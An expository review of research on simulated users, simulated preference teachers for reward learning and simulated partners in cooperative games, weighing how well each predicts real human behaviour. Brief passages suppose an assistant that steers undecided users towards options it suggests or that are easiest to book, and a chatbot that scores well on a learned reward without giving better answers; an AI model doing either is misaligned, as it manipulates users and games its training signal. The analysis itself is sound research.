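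In one scenario, a shopper wants dairy-free, gluten-free protein powder that costs no more than 45 dollars. She would prefer it without genetically modified ingredients, but will be partly satisfied if it contains them. She wants strawberry flavour but will settle for vanilla. She also wants a pack of 19 servings, but may say so only if the agent mentions that size. If the agent asks a general question about size, she must deflect it.

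The instructions include the 19 servings from the beginning, so "triggered" describes when the user speaks rather than when she forms the preference. This is clearer in a travel scenario, where the triggered preference is to avoid United, Alaska and American Airlines. Most travellers with such an aversion would have had it before the conversation.

The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in 29.1% of shopping scenarios and 21.0% of travel scenarios. These rates are low partly because a single missed preference counts as failure. A travel scenario has about 11 preferences, and an agent that met each one 90% of the time, independently, would meet all 11 only about 31% of the time. The scores for each kind of preference are more informative, and the table shows them for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the standard prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1.

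| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecified | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Soft | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

*ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind in both settings. The shopping results support this, but in travel Claude and two other models scored slightly lower on unachievable preferences. The shopping figure is also based on only about 35 triggered preferences, and it was partly lowered by the simulator, which in an automated test stated a triggered preference in only 78.2% of the shopping cases where it should have. The agents also sent few messages. In shopping, Claude sent the user about two per conversation, which left few chances to mention something the user hadn't thought of.

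A second language model checks each of the simulated user's replies against the instructions and has the simulator rewrite any that conflict with them, up to five times. This prevents the simulated user from accepting a product that violates a hard preference, for example. The check makes the benchmark fairer to agents, because a careless reply could mislead them, but it would also remove a reply from a shopper who had changed her mind.

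### A tree of intents

Researchers can use simulated users of this kind to train an assistant as well as test one. In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user for tasks such as writing a story or drawing a picture, where people often don't know what they want until they see a draft.

Their simulated user has one or more trees of intents, which run from broad to specific. A branch might lead from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat". A language model builds the trees from a finished work by listing the requirements the work meets, making the list more abstract in several steps, and arranging the results in order. Each work yields about 27 intents on average. The user begins with a few of the broadest intents and can discover another only after discovering the one above it.

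Each of the simulated user's intents is undiscovered, emerging or discovered. The user discovers an intent immediately if the assistant asks about it specifically or produces a draft that satisfies it. For example, "Would you like a cat?" can reveal that the user wants a cat, but "What kind of pet?" cannot, because the user has no answer yet.

Suggestions that are related to an intent but don't match it help more slowly. The program draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each intent, and each related alternative the assistant offers adds 0.25 toward it. For example, if the threshold for "a cat" is 0.6 and the assistant suggests a dog and a rabbit, the total of 0.5 is too low, so the threshold drops by that amount to 0.1. If the assistant suggests a hamster on the next turn, that adds 0.25, which exceeds 0.1, and "a cat" moves from undiscovered to emerging. The threshold then returns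 to 0.6 for the next step.

The state of an intent determines what the simulated user can say about it. Suppose she wants a cat but hasn't discovered that yet. At first, she can say that the subject feels wrong but not why. While the intent is emerging, she can only hint at a smaller, more domestic animal. Once she has discovered it, she can ask for a cat.

Because the program knows the state of every intent, it can calculate a reward for each reply by the assistant:

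R = |Iₜ₊₁| − |Iₜ| − min(0.001 × max(0, n − 250), 1)

Here Iₜ is the set of intents the user has discovered by turn t, and n is the length of the reply in tokens (words or pieces of words). A 650-token reply that opens two intents gets a reward of 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. The length penalty discourages the assistant from listing every possibility. Kim and colleagues used this reward to choose the better of two replies at each turn and trained small language models on the results.

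In creative writing, the model Qwen3-8B had a discovery score of 45.2 after training, compared with 39.0 when it only had a prompt telling it to help users discover what they wanted. Llama-3.1-8B showed no gain in technical writing. Llama's average gain over the three kinds of task persisted when the researchers changed the language model behind the simulated user, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on one simulator's phrasing.

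Kim and colleagues also tested a trained assistant with 75 people, whom they asked to write a story, poem or personal essay. They randomly assigned participants to the trained Qwen model, the original model or the original model with the prompt. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the prompted one. If the three groups were the same size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Participants who used the trained model also rated their finished text higher and spent less time on the task. Some said the model had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming.

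This is evidence that training with such a simulator can produce an assistant people like. It doesn't show that people's intents form as the tree describes, because an assistant that offers concrete options early could please people for other reasons.

### Changes between tasks

Each of the three designs covers a single conversation. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows 56 simulated users through sequences of tasks such as ordering food, visiting shops and booking travel. The users have more than 2,000 preferences in total, such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition. A preference may appear, disappear or change between tasks.

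The agent has to infer the user's preferences from earlier conversations and from records of what the user browsed, ordered and reviewed, many of which are irrelevant or misleading. If a user who usually orders spicy noodles orders plain rice one evening, the agent has to decide whether the preference has changed or the order was an exception.

With the full history available, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 50.3% of attempts, and in all four attempts on 33.7% of tasks. Tracking changes is only part of the difficulty, because even when the researchers gave agents the user's correct preferences for each task, the two best model families averaged only 52.7% and 51.2%. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent notices that a user's preferences have changed.

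These users can abandon a preference, which a CoPref shopper never does. But the changes follow a schedule the researchers wrote, and the agent can't cause or prevent them.

### What the agent cannot change

The designs differ in what can develop, but in each of them the correct outcome is independent of what the agent says.

| Design | What can develop | What brings it about | Where the correct outcome comes from |
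|---|---|---|---|
| CoPref | new features come to matter | the agent's questions, examples and explanations | the target item |
| *ACCORD* | hidden wishes come out, and some give way to a fallback | the agent mentions a value or reports that something is unavailable | the written scenario |
| DiscoverLLM | broad intents become specific | the assistant's questions, options and drafts | a finished work |
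| VitaBench 2.0 | preferences appear, disappear or change | a schedule between tasks | the preferences on the schedule |

None of the four simulates the inconsistency of the gamblers who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. The simulated users' preferred values don't depend on how the agent words a question. When a simulated user contradicts herself, as the dress shopper seemed to do about stretch, the designers have to treat it as an error. One of *ACCORD*'s automated tests fails the simulator if the user accepts a product that conflicts with something she said earlier.

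These simulations also leave out regret. CoShop ends when the shopper picks an item, and ACCORD ends with a purchase or a completed set of bookings, so the simulated user never experiences what was chosen. VitaBench 2.0 continues after a purchase, but the records that the agent sees next are part of the prepared task. A simulated user therefore cannot come to dislike a restaurant after the agent's booking there goes badly.

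An agent also can't lead any of these users to a different end point. The simulated shopper in *ACCORD* comes closest, since she settles for vanilla when the agent reports that strawberry is unavailable, but the scenario already lists vanilla as the fallback. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own design, which they describe as modelling discovery rather than construction because the assistant can reveal only possibilities that the user is already disposed towards.

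An assistant that trains on such users can't mislead them about what they want, because their preference tree never changes. If it keeps offering options until one works, it is rewarded for discovering a preference. A real person without such a tree might adopt the same option merely because the assistant suggested it, and nothing in the training would discourage this.

### Why scoring needs an answer in advance

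The designers had a practical reason for fixing the end point. Kim and colleagues explain that nobody can observe a real user's unformed intents during a natural conversation, so a training program has nothing to reward. CoShop also needs a fixed end point because it gives a score of 1 if the shopper's choice equals x* and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the right outcome depends on the conversation. A traveller who cannot rank a week by the sea against a week at her sister's talks to two agents. One asks whom she has missed this year, and she books a train to her sister's. The other asks when she last had a proper rest, and she books a room by the sea. If the scenario's author had written "sister" as the target, the second agent would fail, even though the traveller would be happy with either trip. If the benchmark instead used whatever she wanted at the end, both agents would pass, but so would one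 that pushed her towards the trip that was easiest to book.

A researcher could accept both trips as correct. This is fairer, but it still doesn't separate the agent that helped her think from the one that pushed her. Some faults count against an agent whatever she ends up wanting, such as misstating a fare or booking a flight when an identical one was available for less. Checking for these faults can catch bad information and waste, but it can't measure how well an agent helped someone make up her mind.

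Saracay and colleagues argue that CoPref shoppers are easier to work with than real ones because their preferences are stable, and that the models still fail. This is a good argument when the agent failed because it never mentioned a feature or never showed an example. But a fixed target also makes the task harder, because the shopper must end up with one particular item out of tens of thousands, while a real customer might be pleased with several.

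CoShop's partial-credit scores show that many failed clothing choices were close to what the shopper wanted. Shoppers working with GPT-5.2 picked the exact target 56% of the time, but their choices scored 91.8 out of 100 for matching the target's features, compared with 68.3 for a baseline that picked at random from an initial search. The agent added much less with books. Readers working with Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the exact target 11% of the time, and their choices scored 83.1, compared with 75.6 for the baseline.

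Chen and colleagues defend constructed preferences as a way to control difficulty and compare agents fairly, and their study excludes open-ended measures of satisfaction. *ACCORD* warns that better scores may not mean more satisfied users. Both positions are reasonable for a benchmark that compares agents, as long as nobody takes its scores to measure how well the agents serve undecided people.

Kim and colleagues offer evidence that their main simplification is realistic. They found a genuine reversal of preference in only four of the 75 conversations from their user study. However, they checked only the conversations that a language model had flagged as likely cases, so they may have missed some. The writing sessions averaged only about 15 minutes, which left participants little time to change their minds.

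Even a perfect count of reversals couldn't show that people were discovering preferences they were already disposed towards, because someone led by an assistant step by step from "an animal" to "a tabby cat" never reverses anything either. Researchers could learn more by giving similar people the same task with different assistants and checking whether they came to want different things. The random assignment in the user study would have allowed this comparison, but Kim and colleagues used it to compare satisfaction and time.

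## What do simulated teachers hide in experiments on learning from preferences?

Unlike the simulated users described so far, a simulated teacher only compares two outputs from an AI system, such as two clips of a robot walking or two answers to a question, and picks the better one. An algorithm estimates a reward function from many such choices, then trains the system to score well on it. Developers train chatbots with this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a wrong assumption about how people choose can affect the finished chatbot.

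### From choices to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that comparing two results is often easier and more reliable than scoring one. But to get scores out of comparisons, the algorithm has to assume how scores lead to choices. Most algorithms assume the Boltzmann formula described earlier, which for two options is also known as the Bradley–Terry model and can be written as

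P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R₁ − R₂)))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two clips. If R₁ = 3, R₂ = 1 and β = 1, the teacher picks the first clip with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%.

A simulated teacher uses the formula to draw choices from known rewards. The learning algorithm works backward from those choices, adjusting its estimated rewards to make the choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, the average of −log P over all the choices. The loss for a single choice is 0.69 if the algorithm currently gives both clips the same reward, 0.13 if it puts the chosen clip 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it puts the chosen clip 2 points behind.

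*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) observes that developers of reward models widely assume, often without noticing, that human labels follow such a formula. When a simulated teacher draws its answers from the formula, the assumption is true by construction, so the experiment can't test it. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), for example, still draws its benchmark labels from a Bradley–Terry model with a hidden reward function.

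### Six teachers with one reward

Lee and colleagues built each of the irrational teachers in B-Pref by changing one thing about an "oracle" that never makes a mistake.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | draws its choice from the formula with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | answers like the oracle but reverses 10% of its answers |
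| Myopic | gives each moment of a clip 10% less weight than the next |
| Skipping | gives no answer if both clips earn too little |
| Equal | declares a tie if the totals are close |

The myopic teacher is a strong distortion. In the walking tasks, the last ten of a clip's 50 steps carry about 65% of the weight.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking robots and on a robotic arm with two tasks. They scored each agent by dividing its true reward by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward function. Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle, skipping and equal teachers but often poorly with the mistaken and stochastic ones. Training the algorithm to be less certain of each label, a standard remedy for wrong labels, helped only marginally. On the four-legged robot, the skipping and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle,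 perhaps because the oracle gives a definite answer even when the difference is trivial.

These results are useful because an algorithm that fails when one simulated answer in ten is wrong is unlikely to work with real people. They would have been very hard to get from human teachers, since the arm tasks took 10,000 or 20,000 questions per run with PEBBLE, and Lee and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times.

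However, all six teachers compute their answers from the same fixed reward function. If the algorithm asks the mistaken teacher the same question many times, about 90% of the answers will be right, so the errors average out. The myopic teacher's errors don't average out, but its answers are still based on a distorted version of a reward that never changes.

None of the teachers has an incomplete preference either. The skipping teacher skips a pair only when both clips are poor, although B-Pref describes the skipped clips as incomparable. The traveller who can't rank a week by the sea against a week at her sister's likes both trips. Both would score above the threshold for skipping, so the skipping teacher would have to pick one.

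### When people choose by a different rule

The formula can also be wrong about what people compare. Suppose a player loses 1 point per step until she reaches a goal. One clip shows her taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows her taking two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time, but most people would surely prefer the first.

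Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible play. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

where R is the clip's total reward and V is the most reward the player could still collect from a position. If the goal is ten steps away, V(start) is −10. The clip that moves towards the goal ends at −8, so its regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. The other ends at −12, so its regret is 4. With negative regret in place of total reward, the choice formula predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

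To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which a van earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. They analysed 1,812 choices between short clips by 50 people. Regret predicted individual choices better than total reward did, but neither predicted them well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for total reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret gave people's actual choices a typical probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% for total reward and 50% for guessing.

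The rule mattered most when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 choices, the algorithm that assumed regret learned near-optimal driving more often than the one that assumed total reward. With about 180 or more, both always learned it. But the researchers had collected some of the choices specifically to help the total-reward algorithm. Without those choices, it did worse than driving at random.

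The researchers also told participants the value of every outcome in dollars, so participants didn't have to decide what they valued. They removed people who preferred hitting a sheep or scored poorly on a comprehension test. The study therefore shows how people judge progress towards a goal they have been given.

A simulated teacher that compares clips by total reward can hide a more serious problem. If the player gains 1 point per step instead of losing 1, the totals for clips of the same length all rise by the same amount, so the teacher's choices stay the same, but the best strategy is now to avoid the goal forever. An algorithm that learns only from those choices can't distinguish the two games. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), points out that many projects use real human choices but still interpret them as comparisons of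 total reward.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people to measure how much accuracy an algorithm loses when it assumes the wrong model of how a person chooses. When the algorithm had the correct model of a person's irrationality, the irrationality sometimes even helped it infer the reward. When it wrongly assumed the Boltzmann formula, the loss of accuracy was far greater than the differences in accuracy between types of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. The algorithm assumes that she saw both and infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

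### How much damage a wrong model can do

No model of people will be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) for algorithms that learn from demonstrations, in which a person performs the task instead of comparing clips.

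Their first result is that when actions can vary continuously, there is always a possible person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the assumed model but whose reward the algorithm gets badly wrong. This person differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. Suppose someone with one unusual goal is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to steer at almost exactly 31.7 degrees. That range of angles is so small that her overall behaviour is still close to the model. But if the only recorded action falls in that range, the algorithm misses overwhelming evidence of her goal.

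Real people are unlikely to differ from the model in such a contrived way. Under an additional condition, Hong and colleagues prove that the expected error has a limit:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how much the person's behaviour differs from the model's, averaged over the situations the person gets into. Halving D halves the limit. The constant c comes from the strong log-concavity condition. In Hong and colleagues' example, if someone prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause her to switch to vanilla. They also found a simple navigation task that violates this seemingly harmless condition.

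Their experiments support the more hopeful result. They simulated demonstrators who misunderstood the physics of a game, were short-sighted or had not finished learning to play. Small errors in the assumed model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Many players misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The algorithm's estimate of the pad's position improved as the assumed model came closer to the players' behaviour.

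However, the "true human" in this last test was a behaviour-cloning model trained on all ten players together, so it was also simulated. The unknown reward was also a single number, the pad's position. More fundamentally, the proof assumes that there is one correct reward to find, so it gives no guarantee for a traveller who forms her preferences while answering.

### When people disagree

Labels usually come from many people, but the algorithm fits one reward function to all the labels. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the algorithm's data, such as who answered, which instructions they followed or what day it was. The term also covers inconsistency within one person. If a traveller's preference depends on how the agent words the question, and the data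 don't include the wording, her answers look as if they came from two people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to unlimited data that covers all pairs equally ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another. Suppose 55% of people rank A over B over C, and the other 45% rank B over C over A. The table shows how often each option wins.

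| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

B gets the highest reward although 55% of people prefer A to B. The best-fitting reward for B is about 0.53 higher than for A, which implies that only 37% of people would choose A over B.

B may still be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 45% of people rank A last. But the developers would have adopted this voting rule without discussing it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes this point about preference learning in general, and notes that a Borda count can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head, as A does here. It also warns that the comparison with voting isn't exact, because an election has a short list of candidates while a chatbot can produce an enormous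 range of answers.

The result depends on which options the researchers include. If they had asked only about A and B, A would have won. People can also manipulate the result. If the 55% falsely claim to prefer C to B, the totals become 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B, and their favourite, A, wins. Simulated teachers have no reason to lie like this.

A single scripted teacher could not reveal any of these problems. A teacher with the majority's ranking would put A first, one with the minority's would put B first, and the algorithm would be right in either case. Adding random noise, as B-Pref does, would not help, because with one underlying reward, an option that usually beats a rival also has the higher Borda count, so the vote and the reward always agree.

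Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are well off and find this a slight nuisance, worth −1 each, while the other 20% gain 10 each. The average benefit is 1.2 per user, but 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. An algorithm can recover it when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, which is roughly the situation a single noisy teacher creates.

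Disagreement can still be detected in the data, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a method that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on human labels for chatbot answers. In half the labels, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The method was not given this distinction. When trained on both halves together, it attributed 53% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves, compared with 89% for the helpful half alone and 77% for the harmless half alone.

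They then used prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. Using the low end of the estimated range as the score reduced that rate to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### AlpacaFarm

A language model can also act as the teacher, so nobody has to write a reward function. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experiments with such teachers lead to the same conclusions as experiments with people. People and language models each labeled which of two answers to an everyday instruction was better. A thousand labels cost about $300 from people and $6 from the simulated teachers.

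A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three people about as often as another person did, but its labels were too consistent. When Dubois and colleagues trained a chatbot on human labels, its answers improved up to a point and then got worse, even though the learned reward kept rising. This decline never appeared with labels from the single prompt, so a researcher relying on them would have wrongly concluded that longer training was safe.

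They therefore built a pool of 13 simulated annotators, using different models and prompts, and reversed 25% of the labels at random. The decline then appeared as it had with people. They suspect that inconsistent labels make the learned reward less accurate, so a system can score well on it without giving better answers.

The random reversals imitate the amount of human disagreement but not its structure. People may disagree because they value different things, as in the example with A, B and C, whereas random reversals are equally likely on every question. As Dubois and colleagues say, the teachers with and without this noise represent the same underlying preferences.

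To compare the training methods, they trained and judged chatbots once with simulated labels and once with human ones. The table shows how often each chatbot's answers beat those of an older model, Davinci003.

| Method | How it uses the labels | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | trains the chatbot against a learned reward | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | writes 1,024 answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward | 45.0% | 50.7% |
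| Expert iteration | trains the chatbot on answers selected in this way | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Binary FeedME | trains the chatbot directly on the preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The simulation ranked the systems in nearly the right order. The rank correlation was 0.98 across all the systems and 0.94 across the six chatbots the researchers had trained themselves, two of which had not used preference labels. This is good evidence that simulated labels can help a researcher choose a method, though it comes from few methods and one small starting model from 2023.

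For the human side of the comparison, Dubois and colleagues chose 16 of 34 crowdworkers because they agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time. Both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators favoured longer answers, so some of the agreement between them may reflect a shared bias.

Training on the noisy pool, the more realistic teacher, produced a worse chatbot than training on the single GPT-4 prompt. When people judged the results, PPO won 55% of comparisons after training on human labels, 50% with the single prompt and 43% with the noisy pool. The chatbot had won 44% before any of this training. So although the noisy pool is better for predicting how a method will behave with human labels, the single prompt is better for building a chatbot without them.

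### Labels from models and from people since 2025

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, links the growing use of language models as judges to the cost of human labels. One of its example prompts instructs the model to be impartial and ignore the order and length of the answers. A teacher that followed these instructions would differ from AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers, who preferred longer answers.

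The way researchers ask for a label also matters. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared two ways of getting labels from Llama-3.1-405B. In one, the model chose between two answers. In the other, it scored each answer and the higher score won. The table shows how often each method's label matched a human label.

| Human labels for | Model chooses | Model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 72.8% | 79.3% |
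| Helpfulness | 68.1% | 74.3% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 81.6% |

The model's direct choices about harmlessness were not much better than guessing, which would match about 50% of the time. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) also found that scoring agreed with people more often. But it had no human scores to check the size of the model's scores against, so it used scores from GPT-4, Llama-3.1-405B and a trained reward model. A strong correlation with those scores shows only that simulated teachers agree with one another.

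A simulated teacher can agree with people often and still lead an algorithm to a different result than their own labels would. In the example with A, B and C, a simulated teacher that always answers like the majority matches 55% of human labels on two of the pairs and 100% on the third, or 70% on average. Two people picked at random would agree 67% of the time, so this teacher looks better than a human one. Yet an algorithm that learns from it puts A first, while one that learns from everybody's labels puts B first. A teacher that answers like the minority matches only 63% of labels, but an algorithm that learns from it also puts B first.

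*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons to distrust such figures. Researchers justify model judges mainly by their correlation with human judgements, but that correlation can look artificially high when people are very uncertain. People and models are also often given different instructions. On one benchmark of summaries, the human judges had a definition of fluency and a five-point scale, while later studies gave models other definitions, or none, and scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100.

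Training a system on each kind of label is a more direct test. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that, for helpfulness and harmlessness, training on GPT-4o's labels gave a win rate of 49.2%, compared with 55.7% for human labels. For summaries, the rates were much closer, at 59.2% with GPT-4o's labels and 60.2% with human labels, but labels from the smaller GPT-4o mini gave 56.4%. A simulated teacher may therefore be an adequate substitute on one task and clearly worse on another.

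*RLTHF* mixed model labels with human ones. People relabelled a targeted 6% or 7% of the comparisons, and the resulting system beat those trained entirely on either kind of label. Having people relabel the same number of randomly chosen comparisons worked less well. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also combines human checking with model judges, and looks for further examples where its reward model performs poorly.

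*RLTHF* attributes its method's advantage over purely human labels to noise and bias in those labels, which is plausible because people make careless mistakes. But the method relabels the whole dataset with its fitted reward model, which can also erase real disagreement. If that model had learned from the 55% and the 45%, it would label B as better than A in every comparison, and the data would no longer show that a majority preferred A.

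## Do simulated partners predict how well an agent works alongside people?

Unlike a simulated teacher, which judges finished results, a simulated partner acts at the same time as the agent, and each one's moves affect what the other should do next. An agent that trains with an unrealistic partner may therefore learn habits that are useless or annoying to a person.

This is less of a problem in competitive games, as Carroll and colleagues show with two small examples. In the competitive one, an agent that plans for the best possible opponent gets 3 points against that opponent and 7 if a human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, an agent that plans for the best possible partner gets 8 points with that partner but only 1 if a human partner makes a mistake. An agent that has only played copies of itself can therefore beat experts at a competitive game like Go and still be a poor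 teammate in a cooperative one.

### Copies of the agent and imitations of people

The cooking game described earlier, Overcooked-AI, was designed to study this problem. Both players earn 20 points for each soup they deliver within 400 steps. The five kitchens require different kinds of teamwork. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the players block each other unless they go round in the same direction.

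Carroll and colleagues trained some agents with copies of themselves (self-play), some in a group of three agents that learned together, and some with an imitation model of human play. They then tested all the agents with a second imitation model, which served as the proxy human. The first two kinds of agent had excelled with their training partners, but with the proxy human they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated people. The agents trained with an imitation model did much better.

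A planning program was more fragile. It did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but when it planned using one imitation model and worked with the other, it often got stuck in a loop and earned few or no points.

Next, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with an imitation model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the best alternative in the other two. The ranking from simulation held with people, but that agent's advantage was smaller.

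Carroll and colleagues suspect that people reduced the gap by adapting. In one cramped kitchen, the self-play agent kept trying to take one route to the serving counter even when a person was in the way, and people learned to move. The proxy human couldn't learn, so the simulation probably exaggerated how much an inflexible agent would harm the team.

The experiment is less informative about absolute scores, because the researchers later improved the agents' training settings and updated only the simulated results. They also removed 41 games with people, some because the player, who may have wanted to see what would make the agent fail, mainly watched it or got in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The imitation models could hardly have predicted such behaviour, because the researchers had also removed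 the worst games from the recordings used to build them.

Results from the card game Hanabi show more clearly how far an agent's score can fall with human partners. Players cooperate to build stacks of cards in order, for up to 25 points, but they see their partner's cards and not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), a self-play agent averaged 23.99 points with a copy of itself, 20.99 with agents from other runs of the same training, and 9.15 with people. Agents that train together can develop private codes that a person wouldn't immediately understand, such as using a hint about red or yellow to mean that the newest card is playable. An agent trained with a method designed to avoid arbitrary codes averaged 15.75 with people.

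### Many partners and no human data

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a varied group of simulated partners instead of an imitation of people. They first trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved three versions of each: untrained, half trained and fully trained. A new agent then practised with all 96 versions. These partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting. They call this method fictitious co-play.

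When the new agent played with a proxy human like the one used by Carroll and colleagues, the team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per round, more than with any of the alternatives, including an agent that had trained with an imitation of people. The average fell to 4.7 when the new agent's training partners were all fully trained. The number of partners mattered less. Training with versions of only four agents still gave an average of 8.4, and using more than 32 brought little improvement.

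In the test with people, 114 participants played 20 one-minute rounds with agents from all the training methods, and after every two rounds they said which partner they preferred. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups. Participants also preferred it to every alternative, though the evidence was weakest for the comparison with the imitation-trained agent (p = 0.047). The simulation had therefore identified the best agent. It had also correctly predicted that training with an imitation model would beat self-play, and that removing the less skilled partners would make fictitious co-play worse. The absolute scores aren't comparable, because rounds lasted 540 steps in simulation and 300 with people.

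The experiment doesn't prove that varied training partners are better than realistic ones in general, because an imitation model with more data might have been a better training partner. Strouse and colleagues built their imitation models from only five human games per kitchen, using half for the training partner and half for the proxy human. Carroll and colleagues had used 12 to 17.

### Why unrealistic partners can help

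Suppose the two players in the ring-shaped kitchen earn 10 points if they go in the same direction and nothing if they collide. The agent can also wait to see which way its partner goes and then follow, which costs 1 point. If a share q of its training partners goes anticlockwise and the rest go clockwise, always going clockwise earns an average of

10 × (1 − q)

while waiting earns 9. An agent that trains with a single clockwise partner has q = 0, so it learns never to wait. Once q exceeds 0.1, waiting pays better. If half of all people go anticlockwise, the first agent will average 5 points with people and the second will average 9.

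For this to work, the training partners only have to differ from one another in ways that make it useful for the agent to watch its partner. They don't have to resemble people. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, the untrained partners were not realistic cooks, but they taught the agent to cope with a partner who contributed little. That helped because the human participants spent most of their time standing still, which a partner trained by self-play rarely does.

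The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. In kitchens with two pots, the other agents strongly favoured one, while people and the fictitious co-play agent used both about equally. One participant said that some partners seemed to know to move around them, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a later agent, CoMeDi, whose training deliberately covers different ways of coordinating. In a test with 25 people, run only in the ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents to beat the average score of people playing with an expert human partner. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

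### The score and what people think of the partner

Even if a simulation predicts the score correctly, people may not like working with the agent. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, participants preferred the imitation-trained agent to one trained in a large group, though teams with either agent delivered about the same number of soups.

MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* describes a 2021 experiment with Hanabi in which the disagreement was sharper. People played with a learning agent trained to cooperate with teammates it had never met, and with a bot that followed hand-written rules. They scored no better with the learning agent and strongly disliked it, even when their team scored well. They found it unpredictable and untrustworthy.

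Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, looked for measurements of AI-only play that would predict such opinions. They had each of many Hanabi agents play 125 games with every other agent, then chose eight types to play with 241 people. Each participant played four games with one agent and four with another, and rated both for teamwork, trust and predictability. The table shows how some of these measurements correlated with the overall rating. The last column leaves out one of the eight agents because it moved at random.

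| Measurement | All agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the participant | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Agent's score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Agent's score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| How often the agent discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's score with other AI predicts people's ratings of it better than its score with those same people does. The table only weakly supports this. Self-play is the better predictor when the random agent is included, but it is easy to guess that people would dislike a partner that moves at random. Without that agent, the score with the participant predicts ratings slightly better.

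The low correlations also partly reflect differences between people. Each agent has only one average self-play score, which cannot explain why two participants rate the same agent differently. A measurement could therefore correlate weakly with individual ratings and still rank the agents correctly on average. But the score with unrelated agents did not rank them correctly, because people gave low ratings to the two agents that scored highest on it.

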